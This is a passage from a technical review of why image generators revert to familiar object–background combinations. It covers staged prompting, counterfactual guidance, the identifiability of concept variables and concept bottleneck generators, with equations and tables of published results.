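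Their method, stage-aware prompting, automates such substitutions. The language model GPT-4o receives the user's prompt, instructions, and 20 worked examples. It explains any conflict it finds, then produces up to three prompts and the steps at which to switch between them. The image generator follows this schedule over 50 steps, ending with the user's request. For a coin floating on water, it starts with a leaf floating on water and switches to the coin at step 4. For a dragon blowing water, it starts with white smoke.

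The table shows results for the generator FLUX.1-dev. GPT-4o scored the pictures from 1 to 5, and Huberman and colleagues rescaled the averages to a maximum of 100.

| Test prompts | Plain prompt | Schedule by GPT-4o | Schedule by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops!, 500 scenes that defy common sense | 78.85 | 85.10 | 80.52 |
| Whoops-Hard, 100 difficult prompts from that set | 44.30 | 62.13 | 59.53 |
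| ContraBench, 40 prompts that conflict with learned associations | 57.16 | 66.16 | 61.16 |
| Simple ordinary prompts | 93.46 | 93.06 | – |

GPT-4o both wrote the schedules and scored the pictures, but human raters also chose the staged version over plain FLUX as the better match 81% of the time. The method doesn't solve the problem, since a score of 62 is only about 3 out of 5. In 63% of the failures, the language model had chosen a poor substitute, and in 33% the generator couldn't draw what the prompt required, such as an empty swimming pool.

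The method doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator could already draw the scenes that staged prompts produce and plain prompts miss. Similarly, in the small models of Park and colleagues, plain prompts missed combinations that other methods could produce. The familiar association seems to enter the image early in generation and persist because the layout is then fixed. This is compatible with the work on text encoders, since a word's embedding may carry the association into the generator, where the early steps make it hard to reverse.

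### Strengthening the unusual part of a prompt

Guidance can also target the unusual attribute directly. CI-Diff, a method that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, propose, compares a rare prompt *r*, such as "a hairy octopus", with a common one *c*, "an octopus". The sampler adds the difference between the two noise predictions to ordinary guidance:

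$$\tilde{\epsilon} = s\,\epsilon(r) + (1-s)\,\epsilon(\varnothing) + k\left[\epsilon(r) - \epsilon(c)\right]$$

Here ∅ is the empty prompt, *s* is the usual guidance strength and *k* is the strength of the extra term. If *s* and *k* are both 1, the samples would ideally follow *p*(*x* | *r*)² / *p*(*x* | *c*), with the same reservations as for ordinary guidance. Suppose a model draws water in 60% of its pictures for "a fish on a desk" and in 90% for "a fish". The new share of pictures with water is then

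$$\frac{0.6^2/0.9}{0.6^2/0.9 + 0.4^2/0.1} = \frac{0.4}{2.0} = 20\%$$

Like ordinary guidance, the extra term can only amplify a difference already present in the model's predictions, so it wouldn't help if "on a desk" had no effect on them.

A large *k* distorts the object, so CI-Diff also controls its outline, which it takes from a picture of the common subject with the background removed. It applies this outline from 10% to 90% of the way through sampling. This suits a hairy octopus, which has roughly the shape of an ordinary one. It would probably work less well for a fish on a desk, because the outline of a swimming fish is wrong for one lying on its side.

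The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's average automated score across the eight categories of RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual objects, from about 79 to 88 out of 100. The gain was 14.5 points for unusual actions but only 2.5 for relations between objects.

Jiang and colleagues describe the extra term as a natural direct effect, the effect a prompt would have if the model's familiar knowledge stayed as it would be without the prompt, but the formula doesn't hold that knowledge fixed. The network processes both prompts with its familiar associations intact, and the sampler subtracts one output from the other. When the common prompt is empty, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance with strength *s* + *k*. In their tests, the method beat plain Stable Diffusion 3.5 even when the common prompt was empty or irrelevant, such as "a car", although the matching subject worked best. Some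 of the benefit therefore seems to come from stronger guidance or from the outline, and some from cancelling what the two prompts share. The method is still useful and, unlike the CoInD penalty, needs no training or attribute labels.

### Fuller text, stronger encoders and reasoning

Longer prompts may not stop models from reverting to familiar combinations. In the one relevant comparison, RPG, which uses a language model to expand the prompt and assign its parts to regions of the picture, scored below plain SDXL in all eight RareBench categories. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a running sunflower with legs, where even an elaborate description failed to overcome the association between plants and stillness. Because RPG also divides up the picture, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fuller wording. Brack and colleagues tested another possible remedy, fuller training captions,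 and found that they help models follow prompts. That improvement may not extend to contradictory prompts.

The evidence that stronger text encoders help is also indirect. Lei and colleagues credit FLUX.2-dev's large encoder for its lead over several open models, but those models differ from it in many other ways. Huberman and colleagues tested ELLA, which connects a language model to the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. It scored 45.19 on Whoops-Hard, about the same as the much newer FLUX.1-dev. Their comparison doesn't include Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the language model, so it doesn't show how much the language model contributed.

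The evidence for reasoning before drawing is stronger, because CF-World tests BAGEL both with and without it. The version with reasoning, BAGEL-CoT, works through the prompt in words before it generates the picture. Qwen3-VL assigned the scores in the table, and the first three rows are averages over five random seeds.

| Test | BAGEL | BAGEL-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Altered law, result stated | 0.30 | 0.44 |
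| Altered law, result inferred | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Common pairs | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Rare pairs | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The gains in the first three rows are several times larger than the variation between seeds. As expected, reasoning improves inferred results, because writing it out can turn an implied result into a stated one. More surprisingly, it also helps when the prompt already states the result, and it narrows the gap between common and rare pairs from 0.15 to 0.07. The rare pairs involve no altered law, so reasoning may help by spelling out the requested arrangement, which would make the model less likely to draw the familiar one. Similar steps may explain some of the closed models' lead, but outsiders can't easily check how those systems process a prompt before drawing it.

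Explicit concept variables have to improve on these methods as well as on plain prompts. Staged prompts and written reasoning both use a language model's knowledge of which things conflict. If a system with concept variables also uses a language model to choose their values, a fair comparison would let the ordinary generator use the same model to rewrite or stage its prompts.

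## What makes a concept variable causal, and can data reveal it?

Adding variables called "object" and "background" to a model doesn't determine what those variables will represent after training. They could have several properties that people associate with causes, and having one doesn't guarantee the next.

### Four properties of a concept variable

The photo library described earlier has 900 pictures of fish in water, 100 of fish on desks, 100 of cups in water and 900 of cups on desks. An ideal "object" variable for these pictures might have four properties:

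1. It predicts the object, so its value tells a fish from a cup.
2. It is statistically independent of the model's other variables.
3. Changing it changes the object and whatever the object affects, but nothing else.
4. It corresponds to something that really varied when the pictures came about.

A variable can predict well without being independent. If the "object" variable responds only to water, it gives the right object for 90% of the library's pictures, but it duplicates the background variable.

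Independent variables can also fail the third test. Suppose a model describes each picture by its object and whether the setting is usual for that object.

| | Usual setting | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 900 (water) | 100 (desk) |
| Cup | 900 (desk) | 100 (water) |

The setting is usual in 90% of the pictures in each row, so these two variables are independent, and together they describe every picture perfectly. But if a user switches the object from fish to cup and leaves the other variable at "usual", a fish in water becomes a cup on a desk, so the background changes too. The object never influenced the setting in these photographs; the library created the association by choosing which pictures to keep.

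A variable with the third property may still lack the fourth. Suppose place and time of day varied separately when photographers took the pictures, and a model has a background slider that runs from a desk at night to open water at noon. The slider changes only the background, but it blends two real factors, so no position gives a desk at noon.

The third and fourth properties are both causal, but in different senses. The third is about how a variable affects the pictures a model generates, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the variable. The fourth is about what produced the training pictures, so testing it requires knowledge from outside the model.

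### When the real factors are dependent

The library's real factors, object and background, have a correlation of 0.8, so they are not independent. A method that requires independent variables will therefore exclude them and may instead produce something like "object" and "usual setting".

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this for a common type of model, the variational autoencoder. It compresses each picture into a few variables and redraws the picture from them. It usually treats these variables as independent. If the real factors are dependent, such a model can match the data perfectly only if its variables mix the real factors. With the correct variables, it would combine objects and backgrounds at random and put half of the fish on desks, but only a tenth of the library's fish are on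 desks.

Their example is foot length and body height. The two are correlated, so a model may learn a single "size" variable, although people can easily imagine one changing without the other.

Labels for the real factors don't necessarily solve the problem. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives a linear example with two quantities, *s*₁ and *s*₂, whose correlation is 0.8. A model learns to estimate both quantities from a noisy measurement of each, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its training data includes the quantities' true values. The table compares three training objectives, and the last column gives the resulting estimate of *s*₁.

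| Objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 | Estimate of *s*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81*x*₁ + 0.14*x*₂ |
| Accuracy and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07*x*₁ − 0.46*x*₂ |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | uses *x*₁ only |

The first objective gives the best predictions on data like the training set. The two quantities usually rise together, so *x*₂ helps correct the noise in *x*₁, but this stops working when the correlation disappears. The second objective subtracts part of *x*₂ to remove a real correlation, and does badly on data both with and without that correlation.

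The third objective requires the learned variables *z*₁ and *z*₂ to be independent once the true value of either quantity is known. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, the condition is

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_i) = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1 \text{ and } i = 2$$

This permits the dependence that comes from the quantities themselves and removes only the dependence that the model adds by mixing them. It requires labels for the quantities, so it can't discover real factors that nobody has labelled.

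### Why pictures alone are not enough

The usual formal goal for discovering factors is component-wise identifiability. In the definition that Kong and colleagues use, each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable:

$$\hat z_i = h_i\left(z_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

Here π is a reordering of the variables and each *h*ᵢ is invertible. The order and scale of the learned variables don't matter. For example, background brightness could be the seventh variable and run from 10 down to −10, as long as that variable doesn't also depend on the object. For the factors to be identifiable, this relationship has to hold for every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data perfectly, not just for the model found in one training run.

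A pair of independent Gaussian variables shows why pictures alone can't provide this. Let *z*₁ be the size of the object and *z*₂ the brightness of the background, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped, gives two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The joint density of the original pair depends only on the sum of their squares:

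$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

The new pair has the same sum of squares, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

Model A samples *z*₁ and *z*₂ and draws the picture from them. Model B samples *u*₁ and *u*₂, converts them back to size and brightness, and draws the picture as Model A does. Both models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures can show which one has the real factors. But raising *z*₁ by 1 changes only the object's size, while raising *u*₁ by 1 raises both size and brightness by about 0.71. Other angles of rotation give infinitely many more such models.

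The problem extends beyond Gaussians. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves an impossibility theorem for any two or more independent variables with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. One such transformation stretches each variable until it is Gaussian, rotates them all together, and then undoes the stretching. A method given only pictures can't tell the original variables from the transformed ones.

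The theorem applies to independent variables and places no restriction on how they produce a picture. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent variables. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), explains that learning the real factors may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method then needs assumptions that restrict the model and that the data satisfies.

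For example, suppose size and brightness were uniformly distributed and could influence the picture only linearly. Their values would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent. A method that required independence could therefore rule out the rotation. But a flexible network, such as an image generator, can mix the two variables and keep the results independent by mapping the square onto itself nonlinearly.

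Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random seed and training settings than on the method. Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels for the true factors.

### Information that can separate the factors

Pairs of related pictures can rule out the rotated variables. If two pictures differ only in the size of the object, one variable changes in Model A and two change in Model B. A method that looks for the fewest changes per pair will select Model A. Träuble and colleagues suggest that neighbouring video frames could supply such pairs, and the method they tested doesn't require the number of changed factors as input.

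Interventions give similar evidence about whole datasets. If photographers repeat a shoot with larger objects and change nothing else, the distribution of one variable shifts in Model A, but both distributions shift in Model B.

Auxiliary information, such as the website a picture came from, can also help if the factors vary differently from one group to another. Suppose that on one website the variance of object size is 4 and the variance of brightness is still 1. The covariance of the rotated variables on that website is then

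$$\operatorname{Cov}(u_1, u_2) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_1) - \operatorname{Var}(z_2)}{2} = 1.5$$

Size and brightness remain independent on every website, but *u*₁ and *u*₂ now have a correlation of 0.6 on this one. Requiring independence within each website therefore rules out this rotation. The argument depends on size and brightness being independent within each website, but objects and backgrounds in the photo library are not independent.

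Once a model has separated the underlying variables, labels can be used to match them to human concepts. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) assume that an earlier stage has recovered the true variables in an unknown order and scale. For each labelled concept, they fit a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that favours using as few as possible. They then match each concept to a different variable, choosing the assignment with the largest total regression weight.

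Fokkema and colleagues prove that this method finds the right variables with high probability from a limited number of labels. In the simplest case, where each concept is just a rescaled variable, the proof requires correlations between different learned variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. The photo library's correlation of 0.8 is far above that. The method may still work at higher correlations, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report good results even when the first stage hadn't fully separated the variables.

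### What captions can identify

A picture and its caption are two views of the same scene. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) study what a model can learn from such pairs with contrastive training, the method behind CLIP. They divide the factors behind each pair into three kinds: content, which is the same in both; style, which may differ between them; and factors that affect only one, such as camera angle or phrasing.

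They prove that ideal contrastive training recovers the content as a block:

$$\hat c = h(c)$$

Here *c* is the whole list of content variables and *h* is an invertible function of it. Matching true pairs tends to remove information from the picture encoder's output that can't be matched by the caption, and separating false pairs tends to keep all the shared content in both encoders' outputs.

This is weaker than component-wise identifiability, because *h* can mix the content variables. If captions always gave both the object's size and the background's brightness, the encoders could learn the rotated variables *u*₁ and *u*₂ and still satisfy the theorem. Contrastive training would then have separated the concepts that captions mention from those they omit, without separating the mentioned concepts from each other.

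Daunhawer and colleagues tested the theory on rendered scenes with 11 known factors. The captions gave the object's shape and position, and named its colour inconsistently. Large enough encodings preserved shape and position well. The captions didn't mention the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour, and the encodings mostly discarded them, so an unmentioned background doesn't get its own variable.

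The encodings also kept some information about how the captions were phrased, even though the theorem rules this out. The researchers attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since the theorem assumes continuous factors. Much of what web captions describe is also discrete, such as the kind of animal or object.

Encodings can retain some information about style because content predicts it. In numerical simulations, the encodings could not predict style when all the factors were independent. They explained 52% to 56% of the variance in style when content factors were correlated only with each other, and style factors only with each other. The researchers attribute this to correlated content needing fewer dimensions of the encoding. When content influenced style, the encodings explained 79% to 89%. Similarly, if captions mention fish but not water, an encoding of "fish" will still predict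 water well.

Real captions also mention different things about similar pictures, and this variation can separate concepts inside the block. *SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture with two captions, one mentioning a bear and a pen and the other a bear and a chair. The method learns a mask for each caption, which selects the part of the picture's encoding that the caption describes and keeps that part as small as possible. Xie, Kong and colleagues prove that, for any group of captions, the method identifies as a block the concepts that all of them mention, and likewise the concepts that at least one of them mentions. The bear can therefore have its own block even if no caption mentions only a bear.

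The proof requires that any selection of concepts found in captions could be made for any scene. Caption writers come close to violating this condition, because they seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. A rare selection still satisfies the condition, but a model may need a lot of data to learn from it. SmartCLIP ranked the right picture first for 66.0% of short captions, up from 56.1% for the earlier method. This is a practical improvement, but it doesn't show that the model separated individual concepts.

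Two concepts stay merged if they always change together in both pictures and captions. Suppose *z*₁ records whether a picture shows a cow and *z*₂ whether it shows mountains, and the two are equal in every training pair. Then for any number α,

$$\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2 = z_1 = z_2$$

If cows and mountains always appear together in the training data, a "cow" variable could respond to the cow, the mountains or any mixture of the two and still have the same value on every training pair. Fokkema and colleagues, who use cows in Switzerland as an example, note that no amount of data can separate completely correlated variables. Having a different word for each in the captions doesn't help if the words always appear together. Pictures and captions of cows on a beach would distinguish the two, as would those of mountains without cows.

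### Recovering only the concepts people want

A picture may depend on thousands of factors, but a user may care about only a few. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to identify only chosen concepts. They assume that a picture comes from hidden variables *z*, and that each concept is a direction *a* in the space of those variables, with the weighted sum ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ as its value.

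Their method compares an unfiltered dataset with others filtered for a concept. In the photo library, 45% of pictures show fish in water and 5% show fish on desks. Keeping only the pictures with fish raises these shares to 90% and 10%. Most of the selected pictures show water, but the filter has doubled both shares, so the change depends only on the object. Comparing the two datasets therefore isolates the object, even though it is correlated with the background.

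The filters in the paper are softer than this. Each selects pictures by a noisy reading of the concept, so that values near a target *b* become more common:

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(z) \propto p(z)\; q\left(b - \langle a, z\rangle\right)$$

The function *q* is a Gaussian density centred on zero. Dividing by *p*(*z*) leaves only a function of the concept's value, so the method does not require the concepts to be independent.

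Rajendran and colleagues prove that *n* + 2 datasets, one of them unfiltered, are typically enough to recover *n* concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift. For five concepts, that means about seven datasets, even if the pictures depend on 1,000 hidden variables. The filters must be varied enough, and for any two concepts there must be a dataset filtered for the first but not the second, and another for the reverse. Recovery doesn't require knowing which concepts each dataset was filtered for. In simulations with two to four concepts and at most eight hidden variables, the recovered concepts had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

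Captions are less clean filters. They seldom mention that a strawberry is red, so selecting captions that say "red" favours red cups over red strawberries. The filter then depends on the object as well as the colour, so comparing the datasets no longer isolates the effect of colour.

The weaker aim also means losing some of the four properties. Rajendran and colleagues don't claim that their hidden variables are the ones that produced the data. They propose generating examples of a concept by sampling from its filtered distribution. For "fish" in the library, those samples would still contain water 90% of the time. The method can tell a fish from its background, but sampling this way doesn't intervene on the fish.

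Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the assumption that concepts are directions and rely on sparse links between classes of pictures and concepts. In their example, sharks are linked to the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles are linked to "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but not from each other.

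The guarantee of identifying every class-related concept depends on a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, some class must have it, and a group of other classes must all lack it but together have every remaining concept. Isolating "ocean", for example, would require one or more classes that lack it but together have "predator", "sleek body" and "shell". If the condition fails for some concepts, the pairwise comparisons still give guarantees for others.

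They also assume that concepts are independent within each class. This is doubtful for fish. A fish on a desk usually lies on its side and a fish in water usually doesn't, so pose and setting would be correlated even among pictures of fish.

Zheng and colleagues recovered known concepts well on synthetic data. On real pictures of clothes, animals, flowers and faces, they varied one learned variable at a time and inspected what changed, such as the sleeve length of a pullover. This is evidence that changing a variable has a recognisable effect, but it can't show that the variable matches a real factor, because nobody knows the true factors behind these pictures.

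### Can anyone check the assumptions on web data?

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about hidden variables, and web images don't come labeled with those variables. A good fit to the data doesn't confirm the assumptions, since Model B fits as well as Model A. Kong and colleagues, whose theory covers image-text pairs, acknowledge that the hidden structure is hard to verify directly on real data. They cite their image generator's strong performance as support, but a generator can improve without recovering the real variables.

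The theory can still guide the choice of data, because developers can partly check some of its conditions. They can search for pictures of fish without water and water without fish, and for captions that mention one but not the other. If there are none, the two concepts may stay merged, and developers can collect pictures that separate them. The partial guarantees of Zheng and colleagues also help, because a failure for dog breeds that share all their features need not affect other concepts.

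This reply justifies using the theory to decide what data to collect, but it doesn't establish that a particular variable in a web-trained model is a real factor. Counting works only for concepts that someone has named, and it can't show whether unnamed factors are independent within a class or website. Researchers could get stronger evidence from rendered or staged scenes in which they set each factor themselves. They could then check whether the model's "background" variable stays the same when only the object changes, including for combinations that are rare on the web.

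## Do labelled concept bottlenecks make image generators less prone to spurious associations?

The most direct way to give a model concept variables is to name them in advance and train them with labels. Koh and colleagues did this for classifiers in 2020, with the concept bottleneck model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design as two functions in a row. One turns an input *x* into a list of concept values *c*, and the other predicts the answer *y* from that list:

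$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y$$

For a photograph of a bird, *c* might hold the wing colour and bill length, and *y* the species. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the species. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it, which may change the predicted species.

In an image generator, a labelled concept bottleneck layer lets a user set concepts such as "smiling" or "blonde" directly. Tests on faces and birds suggest that this changes the named concept more often than some standard methods do. But the two main papers don't measure how often correlated concepts change too, so they give little evidence that the layer reduces spurious associations.

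### Building the layer into a generator

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) add a concept bottleneck to variational autoencoders, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In a diffusion model, the bottleneck sits in the middle of the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement.

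The layer receives the network's internal state *h* and computes two vectors for each concept *i*: *w*ᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present, and *w*ᵢ⁻ for when it is absent. From these it estimates the probability *ĉ*ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

$$w_i = \hat c_i\, w_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, w_i^-$$

To turn a concept on, the user replaces *ĉ*ᵢ with 1. No list of *k* named concepts can describe everything in a face, so the layer also has an extra vector, *w*ₖ₊₁, for whatever the labels leave out. The total loss is

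$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The task loss is the generator's usual loss, and the concept loss compares each *ĉ*ᵢ with its label. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine between each concept's vector and the extra vector, so it is zero when every concept's vector is at right angles to the extra one. Ismail and colleagues use it to discourage the extra vector from duplicating the named concepts.

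On faces, removing the orthogonality loss from a GAN reduced the success rate of edits from 25.6% to 19.9%, and removing the concept loss reduced it to 11.0%. Removing the extra vector reduced it to 16.5% and made the pictures much worse. The full model's picture quality was about the same as without a bottleneck.

### Adding the layer to a trained generator

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) splits a trained generator in two and inserts an autoencoder between the halves. The first half turns noise into an internal state *w*, and the second turns *w* into a picture. The autoencoder's encoder *E* compresses *w* into concept scores and 40 unlabelled numbers, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *w* from these. Training updates only *E* and *D*, not the generator's weights.

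Training combines three kinds of loss:

1. The reconstruction losses compare the rebuilt state and picture with the originals.
2. The concept loss compares the encoder's scores with labels that a separate classifier *M* assigns to the generated picture.
3. For the intervention losses, the procedure swaps a random concept's scores, for example those for "smiling" and "not smiling", and generates a new picture. It takes *M*'s labels for the original picture, changes only the chosen concept, and compares the result with *M*'s labels for the new picture. It makes the same comparison with the scores that *E* reads from the edited state.

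A user can edit a picture with the same kind of swap, or the system can search for a small change δ to the state that makes the encoder read the desired concepts *c*\*:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L_c\big(E(w+\delta),\, c^*\big)$$

The limit ε is usually 0.1, and the search takes 50 gradient steps. The edited state goes to the back half of the generator, so this kind of edit doesn't use the decoder. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore also tested the encoder alone, trained using only the concept loss, and called it a concept controller. They acknowledge that it isn't a concept bottleneck model.

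Both versions need much less training time than the method of Ismail and colleagues. For one diffusion model, the autoencoder took 29.5 hours on a graphics processor and the controller took 8.3, compared with 240 for their method.

### How often the named concept changes

Both papers report a metric called steerability. The researchers collect generated pictures in which a classifier does not find a concept, turn the concept on, and generate each picture again from the same noise. Steerability is the percentage of new pictures in which the classifier finds the concept.

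The table covers photographs of birds with 10 concepts and celebrity faces with 8 or 40 concepts. The ordinary models are ACGAN, a conditional GAN, and a diffusion model with classifier-free guidance.

| Method | GAN: birds | GAN: faces, 8 | GAN: faces, 40 | Diffusion: birds | Diffusion: faces, 8 | Diffusion: faces, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
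| Built-in bottleneck | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Added autoencoder, scores swapped | 19.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| Added autoencoder, optimised edit | 45.1 | 59.9 | 58.3 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Concept controller, optimised edit | 49.3 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

The ordinary models also received concept labels, so labels alone don't explain the built-in bottleneck's lead. However, the ordinary models' scores are suspiciously low for models trained to respond to these labels. The test is demanding, because each edit starts from noise that produced a picture without the concept, but these models may also have been weaker than is typical for their type. Kulkarni and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce the built-in bottleneck's results with the released code, so they copied its scores from the original paper.

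Among GANs, the built-in bottleneck's advantage also depends on how many concepts users set at once. The bottleneck GAN did best with up to three concepts, but with five it got 36.0% right on average, compared with 55.0% for ACGAN. In diffusion models and variational autoencoders, the bottleneck outperformed the ordinary models at every number tested, from one to five.

Ismail and colleagues also inspected 50 faces from their variational autoencoder after setting "male" and "smiling", and found an 87% match with the requested values. The automatic test gave only 14% and 19% for the same two concepts. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though some of the 50 faces may already have had the requested values.

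The controller's results weaken the case for the bottleneck architecture. The controller did better than swapping scores in the bottleneck in all nine combinations of generator and dataset that Kulkarni and colleagues tested more extensively. It edits images using an ordinary generator and a network that reads concepts from the generator's state. The generator could evidently already draw many of these changes, as in the small models that Park and colleagues studied.

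In diffusion models, the added layer also acts late. Kulkarni and colleagues use it only at noise levels below 400 on a scale of 1,000, because concepts are hard to read in noisier pictures. With 50 sampling steps, the layer acts only in the last 20. A smile can still appear at that stage, but Huberman and colleagues found that a scene's layout forms much earlier, so the layer would probably act too late to move a fish from water to a desk.

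### Where the labels come from

A labelled variable learns whatever its labels record, even when those labels are wrong. Ismail and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for empty cups and kept 1,000 pictures in which the cup contained water. They added these pictures to the training data of a bottleneck model with the labels "empty" and "cup". When they turned on "empty", the bottleneck model drew cups that weren't empty.

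They present this as an advantage for debugging, since a mismatch between the variable and the picture points to the faulty label. The case also shows how one generator's spurious association can pass to another through pictures and labels. The user still has to notice the water, and fixing the fault requires correcting the data.

Kulkarni and colleagues say their method needs no labelled photographs, because *M* can be CLIP, given only the concepts' names. Their main results, though, rely on classifiers trained on labelled photographs. The next table compares results on high-resolution faces with different sources of labels. The intermediate version of CLIP uses 128 labelled photographs.

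| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Steerability, scores swapped | Steerability, optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with names only | 67.3% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| CLIP with 128 labelled photographs | 76.1% | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Trained classifiers | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% |

CLIP's associations can do more harm than random mistakes. If CLIP recognises smiles more readily on women, the encoder learns to copy this tendency, and the intervention loss rewards the decoder for raising CLIP's "smiling" score by making a man look more feminine. Qu and Xie also found that CLIP is less accurate on unusual pairs, where a developer most needs correct labels. Trained classifiers may have similar faults if they learned from photographs with the same correlations.

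A variable has learned a concept shortcut when it gives the right value by relying on something that merely accompanies the concept. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier wrongly labels a picture as a barbershop because its variable for "a sign that says barbershop" is strongly active, although no such sign is visible. Suppressing that concept corrects the prediction, but someone first has to compare the variable's value with the picture.

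*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with a caption and trains a classifier only on the text. The paper describes the result as free of leakage by construction, because the classifier has no access to the image. But a large image-text model writes the captions. If it mentions water because there is a fish, the caption passes that association to the classifier.

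### Whether correlated concepts stay put

A method can score high on steerability and still cause large side effects. Suppose two methods are each used to add smiles to 1,000 images of unsmiling men. Method A succeeds with 600 but turns 300 of those men into women. Method B succeeds with 400 and turns 4 of those into women. Method A has the higher steerability, 60% against 40%, but produces only 300 smiling men, compared with 396 for Method B.

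Neither paper reports how often changing one named concept also changes others. Ismail and colleagues say their method doesn't require named concepts to be separate from each other, since the orthogonality loss applies only between the named concepts and the extra vector. Kulkarni and colleagues train against side effects with intervention losses that penalise a change in any named concept other than the chosen one, but they don't report whether the other concepts stayed the same on test pictures.

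Their evidence is mostly visual inspection. They judge that optimised edits change other concepts less than swapped scores do. When they pushed edits beyond the normal range, hair or skin colour sometimes changed too, and they suggest developers could use this to find spurious correlations. They list the lack of a side-effect measure as a limitation, and say an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" could change hair colour without affecting the score.

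The researchers consider such changes hard to detect automatically when they fall outside the named concepts. But they already had a classifier for every named concept, so they could easily have detected changes within the list by running all the classifiers before and after each edit and counting the differences.

The eight face concepts would make a good test because they include "male", "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup", and few men in such photographs wear lipstick. The papers call this set balanced because each concept is present in about half of the pictures, but pairs of concepts can still be correlated. For example, half the faces could be male and half could wear lipstick, with no overlap.

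However, some changes are legitimate. A smile raises the cheeks, so the label "high cheekbones" may change with "smiling". Counting side effects therefore requires a judgement about which attributes affect which others.

Researchers sometimes want one correction to a classifier to change several concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that model correlations between concepts, because users may otherwise have to correct each concept separately. If someone tells a classifier that a bird has webbed feet, it makes sense to raise the probability that the bird swims. An image generator that updated correlated concepts this way would put lipstick on a man when the user asked only for makeup.

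### How a "smiling" variable can carry gender

Even with perfect labels, a variable can hold more than its name suggests, a fault known as leakage. Suppose a "smiling" variable takes these values:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Not smiling | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the smile variable identifies every smile correctly, but its exact value also encodes the person's gender, and a flexible decoder can learn to use that information. If a user then raises the value for an unsmiling man from 0.01 to 0.99, the decoder produces a smiling woman. Swapping the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling" turns 0.01 into 0.99 and 0.10 into 0.90, so a steerability test would count every swap as a success even though every face would change gender as well as expression.

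Such a code raises the concept loss only slightly. If the four kinds of face are equally common, the average concept loss is about 0.058, compared with 0.010 for a variable that uses only 0.99 and 0.01. Learning which of two equally common genders to draw can reduce a likelihood-based task loss by up to ln 2, or about 0.69. If no other variable carries gender, encoding it here can therefore lower the total loss. The intervention losses of Kulkarni and colleagues would discourage this particular code if gender were among the named concepts, but they can't be applied directly to unnamed ones.

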